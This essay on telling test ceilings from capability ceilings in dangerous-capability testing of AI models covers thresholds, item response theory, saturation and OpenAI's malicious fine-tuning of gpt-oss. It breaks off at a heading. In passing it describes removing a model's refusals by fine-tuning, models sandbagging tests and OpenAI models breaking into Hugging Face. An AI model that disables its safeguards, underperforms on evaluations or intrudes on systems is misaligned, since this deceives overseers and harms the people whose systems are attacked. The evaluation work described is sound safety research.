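# Test ceilings and capability ceilings in dangerous-capability testing

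## What a plateau in a dangerous-capability test can mean

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. AI developers run these tests on new models to help decide how closely to guard them and whether to release them. Scores tend to rise from one model to the next and eventually level off. This plateau can mean either that the test can no longer register improvement, so a better model gets the same score as a worse one, or that the models have stopped improving. The two look alike on a chart, but the difference matters a great deal for safety because in the first case models can become more dangerous while their scores stay flat.

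The *test ceiling* is the highest score a test can give in practice. It may be below 100%, since some questions have wrong answer keys and some tasks are impossible as set. *Headroom* is how much further improvement the test could still measure. The *capability ceiling* is the best performance a model can reach under a stated kind and budget of adaptation. *Adaptation* here means the changes a user or attacker could make to a released model, such as fine-tuning it (training it further on chosen examples) or connecting it to tools.

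### Thresholds, safeguards and rule-outs

Dangerous-capability tests are meant to inform decisions. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps that should come before anyone writes a test question. Evaluators first establish which decision depends on the result. They then describe who might do harm and how (a threat model), and use this to work out which capability would make the critical difference and at what level it becomes dangerous. In the paper's running example, an authority has to decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system, and it worries that software developers employed at critical infrastructure could use the system to attack their own workplace. These developers can already program, so a test of programming would be irrelevant. They lack the skill of moving from machine to machine inside a network. The paper sets the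 danger threshold at a system whose code does this and causes damage, such as wiping a server, one time in ten.

Such a line is called a *capability threshold*. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) defines it as the level at which access to a model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. Developers write thresholds into their safety policies and attach safeguards to them. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), included in its definition that reaching a threshold signalled a need to upgrade the safeguards.

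OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for each area of risk it tracks. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. One way to count as Critical is to be able to find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help. A High model needs robust safeguards before release and security controls during development. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it, and the policy is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate ones.

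Because so much is at stake above the threshold, the most useful result for a developer is a *rule-out*, a finding that the model falls below it, which justifies lighter safeguards. Shah and colleagues say the tests are typically used this way, to argue that misuse is implausible because the model lacks the capability. OpenAI used this argument for some time, writing in April 2025 that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity.

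In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for an upcoming model, Astra. This was a weaker claim than saying that Astra had reached that level, but OpenAI still treated the evidence as a reason to act. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited that evidence, and a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by other OpenAI models, as reasons to urgently strengthen its monitoring, alignment and containment. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that most of the document described only as hypothetical.

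### Why evaluators look for the maximum

Confidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability should depend on how hard evaluators tried to bring that capability out. If a model fails a test because nobody gave it a code interpreter, the failure reflects the set-up rather than the model's capability. Evaluators therefore use *elicitation*, which means trying to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools, fine-tuning or more computation. OpenAI describes its aim as measuring "the full extent of model capabilities".

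Shah and colleagues give several reasons for putting effort into elicitation. Someone who steals a model, or downloads one that the developer has published, can fine-tune it to remove its safeguards, so a test of the well-behaved version would understate what the modified model can do. People also find new techniques after a model is released. Shah and colleagues cite Glazunov and Brand, who in 2024 raised scores on a cybersecurity benchmark up to twentyfold by giving models tools and letting them reason step by step, among other changes. Elicitation also helps verify that nobody has altered the model to fail the test despite having the ability it measures.

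The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, calls these "maximal capability evaluations". Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) recommends that evaluators simulate the adversaries in their threat model, from people using common jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) to groups able to remove the safety training altogether. Some teams keep versions of a model that seldom refuse, for testing only. The Forum also advises leaving a margin for better techniques, or treating a result as valid for a limited time, because people may be able to elicit a capability a few months after launch that they couldn't elicit before.

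### Score, capability, threshold, threat

Talk of how dangerous a model is tends to run together four things that can move independently.

The score is a model's result on a particular test on a particular day. *Latent capability* is what the model can actually do. Nobody observes it directly, and Gekker and colleagues point out that evaluators can only estimate it through indirect tests and expert judgement. They imagine two models that solve the same hacking challenge, one efficiently and the other clumsily. Both pass, so the result doesn't show which model is better.

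*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) shows that models with identical scores on easy questions can still differ in capability. The researchers split benchmark questions in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity into easy ones, which the three strongest earlier models had all answered correctly, and harder ones. They then took sixteen newer models and looked only at easy questions that each had answered correctly, so their scores were identical. The models still differed on the harder questions, as measured with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates a model's ability and the difficulty of the questions together. An AI judge compared the written records of how models had solved the easy questions, two at a time. The forecast of capability from these comparisons had less than a fifth of the squared error of one that gave every model the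 average capability of its predecessors. The records of the easy work therefore contained information about differences in capability that the scores did not.

People choose a capability threshold, and to use it they have to translate it, roughly, into a test score. Shah and colleagues give the example of a threshold at which a model helps an amateur build a bioweapon that "meaningfully" increases the amateur's ability to cause severe harm. Someone has to decide what "meaningfully" means and which weapons count. Since no one can ethically test whether amateurs succeed in building the weapon, evaluators use a *proxy task*, a safe, scorable task that stands in for the harmful one, such as a multiple-choice exam on how to synthesise a pathogen. Because tests cannot run constantly, developers also set an alarm score below the threshold to leave time to prepare safeguards.

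The threat depends on the model, who uses it and what defences they face. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, uses the image of a gate and a ladder. The gate is the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor, and the ladder is the money, expertise, laboratories and staff the actor has for reaching it. AI adds some of the missing rungs. It may explain uranium enrichment to anyone who asks, but it supplies no centrifuges, so the same model poses very different risks when used by a novice and by a state with a nuclear programme. Defences matter as well. In an example from Gekker and colleagues, even impressively written malicious code will probably do no damage in a monitored network if most basic security products would catch it.

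The threat from a model can rise while its test score stays flat. The model may be improving in ways the test can't detect, or its capabilities may be unchanged while attackers acquire the equipment they lacked.

### Three curves that can go flat

People who report a plateau do not always say what is on the horizontal axis. There are at least three possibilities, and a flat line means something different for each.

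A score can plateau as evaluators put more work into eliciting a single model's capabilities by improving the prompts, adding tools and fine-tuning. If the score levels off while higher scores are still possible on the test, the evaluators have probably got as much from the model as their methods allow. That is evidence of a capability ceiling for those methods and that budget, although the score could also level off because the team has run out of ideas.

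Another axis is computation at test time. The model and its tools stay fixed, and the evaluators let the model reason for longer before it answers or make more attempts. This is also a form of elicitation, and both Shah and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum list it beside prompting, but it deserves its own axis because adding computation takes only money, not ingenuity. If the score levels off below the test's maximum, that would mean a richer attacker gets nothing more from this model, in this set-up, than a poorer one. If the score is still rising when the evaluators' budget runs out, their last score is only a lower bound on what someone who spent more could reach. Neither result shows what fine-tuning might add.

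Plateaus across successive models get the most public attention. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) looked for them in 60 language-model benchmarks, most of them tests of general ability, and found signs of saturation in nearly half. They use *saturation* to mean that leading models score near the test ceiling and can no longer be told apart, and *stagnation* to mean that leading models cannot be told apart even though their scores are well below the ceiling. Only stagnation suggests that progress in the domain has stalled, and it is weak evidence. Akhtar and colleagues note that noise or an insensitive benchmark can also cause stagnation, and that scores may start rising again when developers change how they build models, for example by introducing reasoning models or models that use tools.

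In practice it is often hard to say which of these states a benchmark is in. Akhtar and colleagues grade benchmarks with an index that compares the gap between the best model and the fifth-best with the statistical uncertainty in that gap:

$$S = \exp(-R^2), \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the two scores and $\mathrm{SE}$ is the standard error of their difference. An index near 1 means that the top models are indistinguishable. On a 400-question benchmark where the top five models score between 88% and 92%, the study's default settings give an index of about 0.84. If the top five score between 28% and 32%, the index is higher, about 0.93, even though models still fail most of the questions. The index measures how closely the top scores are bunched, and the researchers say it can be high when scores are low, so the test ceiling has to be found separately.

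The three curves may not all plateau together. A new model may score no higher than its predecessor under a standard prompt but much higher once both have tools, so a plateau across models does not show that any of them has reached its capability ceiling. If scores plateau at the test ceiling, they support none of the interpretations above, whichever curve is flat, and show only that the model performs at least as well as the test can measure.

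### "Adapt until the score stops improving"

Shah and colleagues say that how much elicitation is enough is an open question. There will always be some further way to improve a model at a task, and they think outspending every plausible attacker would probably be a poor use of safety effort. The Frontier Model Forum sensibly advises matching what relevant adversaries could realistically achieve, but a team has no clear way to tell when it has done so. The most obvious sign is the score, so a team could adapt the model until the score stops improving, then report the last score as the model's full capability. A team with a deadline is likely to use this stopping rule, though it isn't really a published standard.

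A plateau in the score is evidence of a plateau in capability only if the score would have risen had the capability improved. Suppose a cybersecurity test has 40 tasks, two of them broken, so the test ceiling is 38. The model solves 29 tasks with a plain prompt, 36 with tools, and 38 after fine-tuning. The evaluators fine-tune for twice as long, get 38 again, and stop because they conclude that the capability did not improve. But the score was already at the test ceiling and could not have risen. The second round of fine-tuning may have achieved nothing, or it may have taught the model to do things harder than any of the 40 tasks, and the score would be 38 either way. If the test had included another 60 working tasks that were harder and that the model kept failing, the same flat result would have been decent evidence that this kind of fine-tuning had stopped helping.

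The rule therefore works only if the test leaves room for higher scores. It also gives the team an incentive to use an easier test, because the score will plateau sooner and the team can finish with less work.

Psychologists and educational testers call the underlying problem the *ceiling effect*. If a class of strong pupils takes an arithmetic test meant for children two years younger, nearly all of them will get full marks. The marks cannot rank the pupils, and extra tuition will seem to have taught them nothing. A survey with an open-ended top income bracket has the same defect, because it puts the well-off and the very rich in one group. The opposite is the *floor effect*. An adult IQ test given to preschool children would put most of them near the lowest possible score, whatever the differences between them. Pharmacologists also use the term "ceiling effect" for painkillers that bring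 no further relief above a certain dose. In that case the drug's effect has levelled off, and the measurement may be sound. The term can therefore mean that a plateau comes from the limits of the test or from a limit in what is being measured.

AI researchers have measured a test ceiling on a benchmark unrelated to dangerous capabilities. *SimGuide* (2026) compares ways of telling an AI agent about the preferences of the person it plans for. The benchmark separated the methods in all five comparisons with Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest of the three models, but in only three with GPT-4o and two with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Where it failed to separate them on Claude, both methods already scored near the top. The benchmark was the same throughout, so headroom depends on the model as much as on the test, and evaluators who rely on the stopping rule need to check for headroom again with every model.

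## How a test runs out of headroom

Psychologists can calculate how much headroom a test has for a given test-taker. Their method, item response theory, dates from the 1950s and underlies exams such as the Graduate Record Examination. AI researchers apply it by treating models as the test-takers and benchmark questions or tasks as the *items*. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, did this with the answers of 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks. They used the two-parameter logistic model, which gives the probability $P$ that a test-taker passes an item:

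$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

The symbol $\theta$ (theta) stands for the test-taker's ability and $b$ for the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the test-taker has a 50% chance of passing. The item's discrimination, $a$, determines how steeply that chance rises with ability. The scale has no natural unit, but when $a = 1$, each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of passing any item by the mathematical constant $e$, about 2.718. Researchers estimate $\theta$, $b$ and $a$ together from a table of which models passed which items.

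An answer is most useful to evaluators when they could not have predicted it. If a model had a 99% chance of passing an item, its pass tells them almost nothing. The theory expresses this as the item's *information*:

$$I = a^2 P(1 - P)$$

Information is greatest when $P$ is one half, which happens when the item's difficulty equals the model's ability. It shrinks towards zero as the item becomes too easy or too hard for the model. The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the estimate of $\theta$ is roughly one over the square root of the total.

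### A worked example

Suppose a test has 100 items, all with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and three models with abilities of 3, 5 and 7 take it. A second test has 100 items with the same discrimination but a difficulty of 5. The two formulas give these expected scores and standard errors:

| Ability | Easy test: score | Easy test: standard error of θ | Hard test: score | Hard test: standard error of θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
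| 3 | 95.3 | 0.5 | 11.9 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 1.2 | 50.0 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 99.9 | 3.3 | 88.1 | 0.3 |

The model with ability 7 has odds of success more than seven times those of the model with ability 5 on every item in both tests. This advantage raises its score by about half a question on the easy test and by 38 questions on the hard test.

The standard errors for the easy test are, if anything, too small, because the approximation behind them fails when a model gets everything right. The model with ability 5 has a 51% chance of a perfect score on the easy test, and the model with ability 7 has a 91% chance. A higher ability always fits a perfect score better than a lower one, so evaluators can't find a best estimate, only a lower bound. A model with an ability of 3.5 would get all 100 items right about one time in twenty, so they can say with the usual 95% confidence that a perfect scorer is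 above 3.5. Statisticians call this a *censored estimate*, because the true value lies beyond the range the test can measure.

Software will usually report an ability estimate even for a perfect score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, like many others, combine the answers with a prior assumption that abilities follow a bell curve centred on zero. The answers alone can't produce an estimate for a perfect scorer, so the result depends on this prior, and every perfect scorer on the easy test gets the same estimate, about 3.4, whether its real ability is 5 or 7.

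*An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) shows the same loss in a simulated population. The simulation kept the items fixed and raised the examinees' average ability until about a quarter of them had perfect scores. Among the top fifth of examinees, the number of distinct ability estimates fell from 369 to 43, and the rank correlation measuring how well the estimates ordered this group fell from 0.545 to 0.276. The paper also tested its proposed alternative scale for reporting ability, which has fixed end points, and found that it did no better at the top. It concludes that the ceiling effect is a loss of information in the data, which no later analysis of the same passes and failures can restore.

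Making the test longer is inefficient if the new items are no harder. For the model with ability 5, evaluators would need about 3,760 easy items to match the precision of the 100 hard ones, because each easy item provides so little information. To reach the same precision for the model with ability 7, they would need more than 27,000.

Sharper items can make a test run out of headroom faster. An item with $a = 2$ yields four times as much information as one with $a = 1$ when difficulty matches ability. For a model five points above that difficulty, it yields about one thirty-seventh as much, because the model is almost certain to pass. A benchmark made of uniformly sharp items at one level of difficulty will therefore work very well for a while and then fail quickly. Real benchmarks are more mixed. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) examined HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning,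 and found that information was highest for items close to the model's ability and that extra discrimination made only a modest difference for items far from it.

### Where real tests are precise

Many benchmark items do not help to tell models apart. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues discarded every item on which all of their models got the same result. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) analysed seven benchmarks for judging answers, mathematics and science, and dropped 8% of the items because every generative model gave the same answer, usually the right one.

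A test of dangerous knowledge has a similar problem. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) fitted the two-parameter formula to several safety benchmarks, including WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge that could be useful for making weapons. For a model of median ability, the vast majority of the WMDP-Bio questions carried little information, and a few highly discriminating questions supplied most of the total. An evaluator who judges the test by its number of questions may therefore overestimate how finely it can separate models. The result does not by itself show that the questions are too easy, since questions that are too hard or discriminate badly are also uninformative.

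Even a difficult test may be least precise at the ability levels evaluators most need to measure. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) analyzes the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions across many subjects. The subset provides the most information, and so measures most precisely, at an ability of −0.35, near where most of the sampled models fall. Precision drops substantially above zero, where the study found only the two or three strongest models and predicts future models will fall. Engineering has 69.1% of its information above zero and mathematics only 41.5%, so the exam has proportionally more headroom in engineering, a difference that a single overall score hides.

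A weakness of the formula is that it treats ability as one number. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared abilities across their eight benchmarks, a single factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, and three factors explained 77%. Those benchmarks measure behaviour such as refusing harmful requests and answering truthfully, so the figures don't apply to hacking or biology, though the general problem does. If evaluators replace easy programming tasks with hard ones that depend on planning, they may add headroom or they may start measuring something else.

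Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, apply the theory to AI systems that improve over time. In their model, each item discriminates best when its difficulty matches the capability of the strongest AI systems, and less well the more a developer's training has exposed the AI to that item. As AI improves, the items in a fixed test stop being useful, starting with the easiest, and only new, harder items can replace them. This follows from the shape of the information curve and needs no special data. They also argue that replacements become more expensive at an accelerating rate, because few people can write questions at the frontier of a field. That acceleration is an assumption of the model, and the supporting evidence on pay for expert evaluators comes from micro1, a platform with over a thousand of them.

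### What sets a test ceiling

Easy items are only one source of a ceiling, and what evaluators should do about a ceiling depends on its source. Some sources hide capability, because the score leaves out better work that the model does or harder work that it could do. Others suppress capability, because the test conditions stop the model from doing work that it could otherwise do.

Easy items hide capability. So do wrong answer keys, and here a better model may even do worse. Land and Bikel allow for this by adding two limits to the formula:

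$$P = c + \frac{d - c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

The lower limit, $c$, is roughly the chance of guessing correctly. The upper limit, $d$, is the probability that an arbitrarily strong model's answer matches the key. For a sound item, $d$ is close to 1. If the key is plainly wrong, $d$ is close to 0, because a strong model will reliably give the right answer and be marked wrong. The test ceiling is the average of $d$ over all items, so a 100-item test with six wrong keys has a ceiling of 94%. Evaluators who don't know about those keys will see a model stuck at 94%, assume the test has six points of headroom left, and conclude that the model has reached its own limit.

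To find bad answer keys, Land and Bikel collected the answers of 114 models to nearly 21,000 items. They fitted each usable item twice, once with $d$ fixed at 1 and once with $d$ fixed at 0, and flagged the item if the second curve fitted better. A flag means that stronger models were less likely to give the official answer. This flagged 874 items. An AI model reviewed the judgements of several strong models and classed 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or as having no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. In one such item, the official answer stated that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings. These rates suggest that about one item in fifteen was unsound, although an AI's verdicts are an imperfect way to check exams for other AIs.

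A low $d$ can mean that the answer key is wrong, but Land and Bikel note that it can also mean that the question is ambiguous or too hard for even the top models. A plateau on a single question therefore raises the same problem of interpretation as a plateau on a whole test. Not every benchmark needs the extra limits. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the four-parameter formula did not improve the fit on any of the eight benchmarks they tested.

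Automatic graders cause the same problem as wrong answer keys. In their study of 60 benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that tests in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified rejected working solutions.

Pass/fail and capped scoring set a ceiling within each task. Suppose a task is to break into a practice server within 24 hours. One model needs 20 hours and another needs 10 minutes, but both pass. The difference could matter a great deal to a defender, who may have hours to notice the slower attack and almost no time to notice the faster one. Similarly, if a program contains 30 security flaws and finding 10 earns full marks, a model that finds 10 gets the same score as one that finds all 30. This kind of ceiling hides capability, but the logs still contain the evidence, so evaluators can rescore old runs on a finer scale.

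Best-of-$k$ scoring counts a task as solved if the model succeeds in any of $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With ten attempts, a model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of passing, and one that succeeds 90% of the time is practically certain to pass. The score therefore hides most of the difference between an unreliable attacker and a dependable one. In item response theory, allowing ten attempts lowers the difficulty of an item with $a = 1$ by about 2.6 points.

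Evaluators still have good reason to use best-of-$k$ scoring. A hacker who can easily try again cares about the best attempt. The method also reveals abilities that a single attempt would usually miss. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 18% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Because best-of-$k$ scoring moves a test's useful range towards harder tasks, it helps when models are near the bottom of the scale but makes the test less useful when they are near the top. Evaluators who also record how many attempts succeeded lose no information.

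Limits on time or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) suppress capability. Suppose that 30 of 100 tasks need more tokens than the rules allow. A model that solves tasks in the usual way can't score above 70, however capable it is, and its failures will look like ordinary failures. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues capped each response at 1,024 tokens. That is enough to see whether a model refuses a harmful request, but it would cut short most attempts at a serious hacking challenge. A better model may find a shorter solution and finish within the limit, so scores can keep rising slowly, which makes the ceiling harder to recognise.

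When a limit has suppressed a capability, evaluators can't recover it by rescoring the logs, because the model never did the successful work. They have to rerun the test with a higher limit. Whether they should depends on the attacker they have in mind. A token limit is a fair part of the test if the attacker would face a similar one, but in most cases an attacker with more money can buy more tokens.

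### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues read 61 documents that AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025 and found 190 benchmarks in them. They kept those that appeared in at least five of the documents and had clear scoring, public documentation and reasonably current leaderboards. They added two more from a search of highly cited papers, and others to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English. Twenty-three researchers recorded properties of each of the final 60 benchmarks, such as age, size and method of construction.

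They graded each benchmark with the index introduced in the previous section, which compares the gap between the best score, $s_1$, and the fifth-best, $s_5$, with its standard error. For scores that are averages over $n$ questions, they calculate that error as

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1 - s_1) + s_5(1 - s_5)}{n^{\alpha}}}$$

with $s_1$ and $s_5$ written as fractions. A statistics textbook would set $\alpha$ to 1. Akhtar and colleagues set it to 0.5, which treats a 400-question benchmark as though it had 20 questions. Their reason is that the benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the full number the very large ones would have tiny standard errors and would almost never appear saturated.

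Akhtar and colleagues classify saturation as high at an index of 0.7 or more and very high at 0.9 or more. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. The proportion with high or very high saturation was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. This simple trend with age was modest and not statistically significant, although the paper's abstract says that saturation increases with age. In a regression that included several benchmark properties, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects.

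The effect of size is partly built into the formula. If two benchmarks have the same top scores, the one with more questions has a smaller standard error and so a lower index, whatever the questions are like. More questions do improve precision, but this finding is weaker evidence than it seems that benchmarks with more questions last longer.

Hiding the test questions made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the comparison could have revealed only a very large effect. Item response theory still gives developers who keep their dangerous-capability tests secret a reason to expect little protection. Secrecy stops a model from memorising the answers, but it doesn't make easy questions harder. Akhtar and colleagues also found no meaningful difference between multiple-choice benchmarks and those that ask for free-form answers.

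Benchmarks written by experts showed less saturation than others of comparable age, and several, including ARC-AGI (a set of visual reasoning puzzles) and BIG-Bench Hard, remained unsaturated in the data after long exposure. This is plausibly because experts write harder questions, which models take longer to master. The evidence is only suggestive, because crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average and the study could not fully separate age from authorship. In their conference slides, Akhtar and colleagues give the first version of ARC-AGI as an example of stagnation that can end after a breakthrough in how developers build models. Scores on an expert-written benchmark can therefore rise quite suddenly.

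The same slides attribute the bunching of scores to cumulative exposure, meaning developers keep working against the same tests for years. The paper, however, says the analysis does not directly identify a cause. Older benchmarks may be saturated because developers have optimised for them, or because their authors wrote the questions for much weaker models.

### What the saturation index measures

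As the previous section's example showed, the index can be higher when the top models fail most of the questions than when they pass most of them. This is because the standard error is larger for scores nearer to 50%, so the same gap between models looks less significant.

LiveBench, a benchmark that its creators update regularly to keep ahead of memorisation, has one of the highest saturation values that Akhtar and colleagues report, 0.99, yet its top models scored only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that this is stagnation, but LiveBench still falls into their category of very high saturation. The count of 29 is therefore a count of benchmarks whose top models have similar scores, and an unknown number of them may have plenty of headroom. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) also read the result narrowly, as a finding about bunched scores, which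 can occur below the top of the scale and depend on the models and test conditions chosen.

The index can also miss a test ceiling. Suppose the best model scores 99% on a 400-question benchmark and the fifth-best scores 85%. The index is about 0.06, which counts as low saturation. The benchmark still separates the top five models, but it has almost no headroom left for the leader. Decisions about dangerous capabilities usually depend on how capable the strongest model is, and evaluators seldom need to rank the field.

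The labels also depend heavily on $\alpha$. For a 400-question benchmark whose best and fifth-best scores are 95% and 93%, raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to the textbook value of 1 lowers the index from 0.93 to 0.24 and changes the label from very high to low. Akhtar and colleagues found similar sensitivity across their sample. Only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept the same label when they changed $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1, and only 23.3% did when they changed it to 0. The order of the benchmarks was much more stable, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.88. The index is therefore reasonable for comparing how tightly benchmarks' top scores are bunched, but it is a poor way to count how many benchmarks are saturated.

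The remaining difficulty is the second condition in Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation, which requires scores near the ceiling in addition to indistinguishable models. They use the best score any model has achieved as a stand-in for the ceiling, because reliable estimates of a benchmark's true ceiling are rare, human results are often missing or inconsistent, and anyone can look up the best score on a leaderboard. But this means the best model is always at the ceiling, and whenever the top five models' scores cluster, the other four are near it too, so the second condition adds nothing to the first. A benchmark on which every model is stuck at 30% would meet both conditions, and the definition would no longer distinguish saturation from stagnation.

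The best observed score is more useful as a lower bound. If a model scores 79%, the ceiling is at least about 79%, allowing for luck, but could be higher. To find out how much higher, someone has to check whether the questions that the best models fail have correct answers that a better model could reach. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), which extends the index to seven writing benchmarks, uses each benchmark's top score alongside its index. This at least distinguishes models bunched at 95% from models bunched at 30%.

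Even the lower bound can fail if a model has learned the test's mistakes. Land and Bikel found that one model, built to rate other models' answers, agreed with the official answer on 78% of the items they had identified as mislabelled, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel could not tell whether the test questions had leaked into the model's training data or its developers had tuned it to the benchmark. In either case, the model got credit on items where a correct answer would be marked wrong, so its score could be above the ceiling for correct answers.

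## What it means for a model to have reached its limit

Suppose evaluators have checked that a test has plenty of headroom, and a model's score has still stopped rising. It is tempting to conclude that the model has reached its limit. But the evaluators have only seen how the model performs after the particular things they did to it, and someone who does something else may get more out of it. A capability ceiling is always relative to a method, a budget and a date. One can write it as a maximum:

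$$C = \max_{m \in M_t,\ \mathrm{cost}(m) \le B} f(m)$$

Here $m$ is one way of adapting and running the model, such as a specific combination of fine-tuning, tools and amount of computation, and $f(m)$ is the model's performance when run that way. The set $M_t$ contains all the ways known at date $t$, and $B$ is the budget.

The ceiling can therefore rise while the model stays the same. A larger budget can't lower $C$, because every method that fit the old budget still fits the new one. $C$ also usually rises over time, as people find new methods and computation gets cheaper. Evaluators try only a few of the possible ways to run a model, so their best result is a lower bound on $C$, leaving aside luck and leaked answers. Repeated failures to exceed a claimed ceiling make the claim more plausible but don't prove it, and a single better result refutes it.

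Elicitation has no natural end, so Shah and colleagues look for the score a model could reach with about as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out. They describe this effort as "quality-weighted" because a few weeks' work by specialists in fine-tuning may achieve more than a year's work by amateurs. Choosing which bad actor to consider requires a judgement about the world outside the laboratory, so two teams with identical results can disagree about a model's ceiling because one is worried about criminals and the other about a foreign state.

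The date matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download. If someone finds a better way to misuse a model that runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can restrict or withdraw the model. But a developer can't withdraw published weights, so a ceiling claimed at release has to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

A defensible claim about a model's limit would look something like this invented example:

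> In March 2026 our team spent up to $200,000 fine-tuning the model, gave it a terminal and a web browser, and allowed ten attempts at each task. Its best score was 29 out of 40. At least 38 of the tasks have working solutions. Doubling the spending did not raise the score.

An attacker with similar skills, tools and money would probably do no better for now, but the model may still be capable of the other nine working tasks.

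Published research rarely gives this much detail. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the test date, and only 21.2% of the full texts on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. They argue that a capability claim that omits the set-up is really a claim about a testing configuration.

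Gringras and Salahshoor also show how small shortfalls could add up. Suppose nine aspects of a set-up, such as the prompt and the tools, each hold the model to 95% of its potential. If the effects are independent, the model performs at 63% of its potential. If each aspect holds it to 90%, it performs at 39%. They acknowledge that independence is a simplification, since a strength in one aspect can make up for a weakness in another, but a set-up with no obvious fault can still leave a model well below its potential.

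### OpenAI's attempt to find the limit of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of its language model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this work. Newer models have long since overtaken the ones in the study, but the study is still a useful case because the researchers stated their assumptions about the attacker.

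The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results), the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could train gpt-oss substantially further but couldn't build a model of similar quality from scratch. The researchers took the attacker's role themselves, using OpenAI's most effective internal training methods.

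They called the procedure malicious fine-tuning. One part trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its general abilities. The rest aimed to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, it practised with a web browser, and for cybersecurity, on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to break into a program or server and retrieve hidden text.

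The researchers mainly compared the most dangerous version of gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold in both areas. If that version did no better than o3, they could argue that it was below High too. They also compared its biology scores with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. If attackers could already download an equally capable model, releasing gpt-oss would add little danger.

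| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge in biology, multiple choice | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Long written answers on biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Lower | Significantly higher |
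| Four outside biology tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

Fine-tuning raised the biology scores substantially, mostly because the model stopped refusing and had a browser. On the long written answers, the released version scored zero because it refused every question, and the fine-tuned version scored above the approximate expert baseline. The model had more trouble debugging laboratory protocols, the skill where early experiments had shown it lagged furthest behind human experts. The researchers created extra training data for that skill, but the model trained on it still scored below the expert baseline.

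The cybersecurity training achieved little. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error. In the simulated networks, which required chaining several steps together, no model succeeded in any of the five environments without hints from the researchers.

### What the shortfalls show

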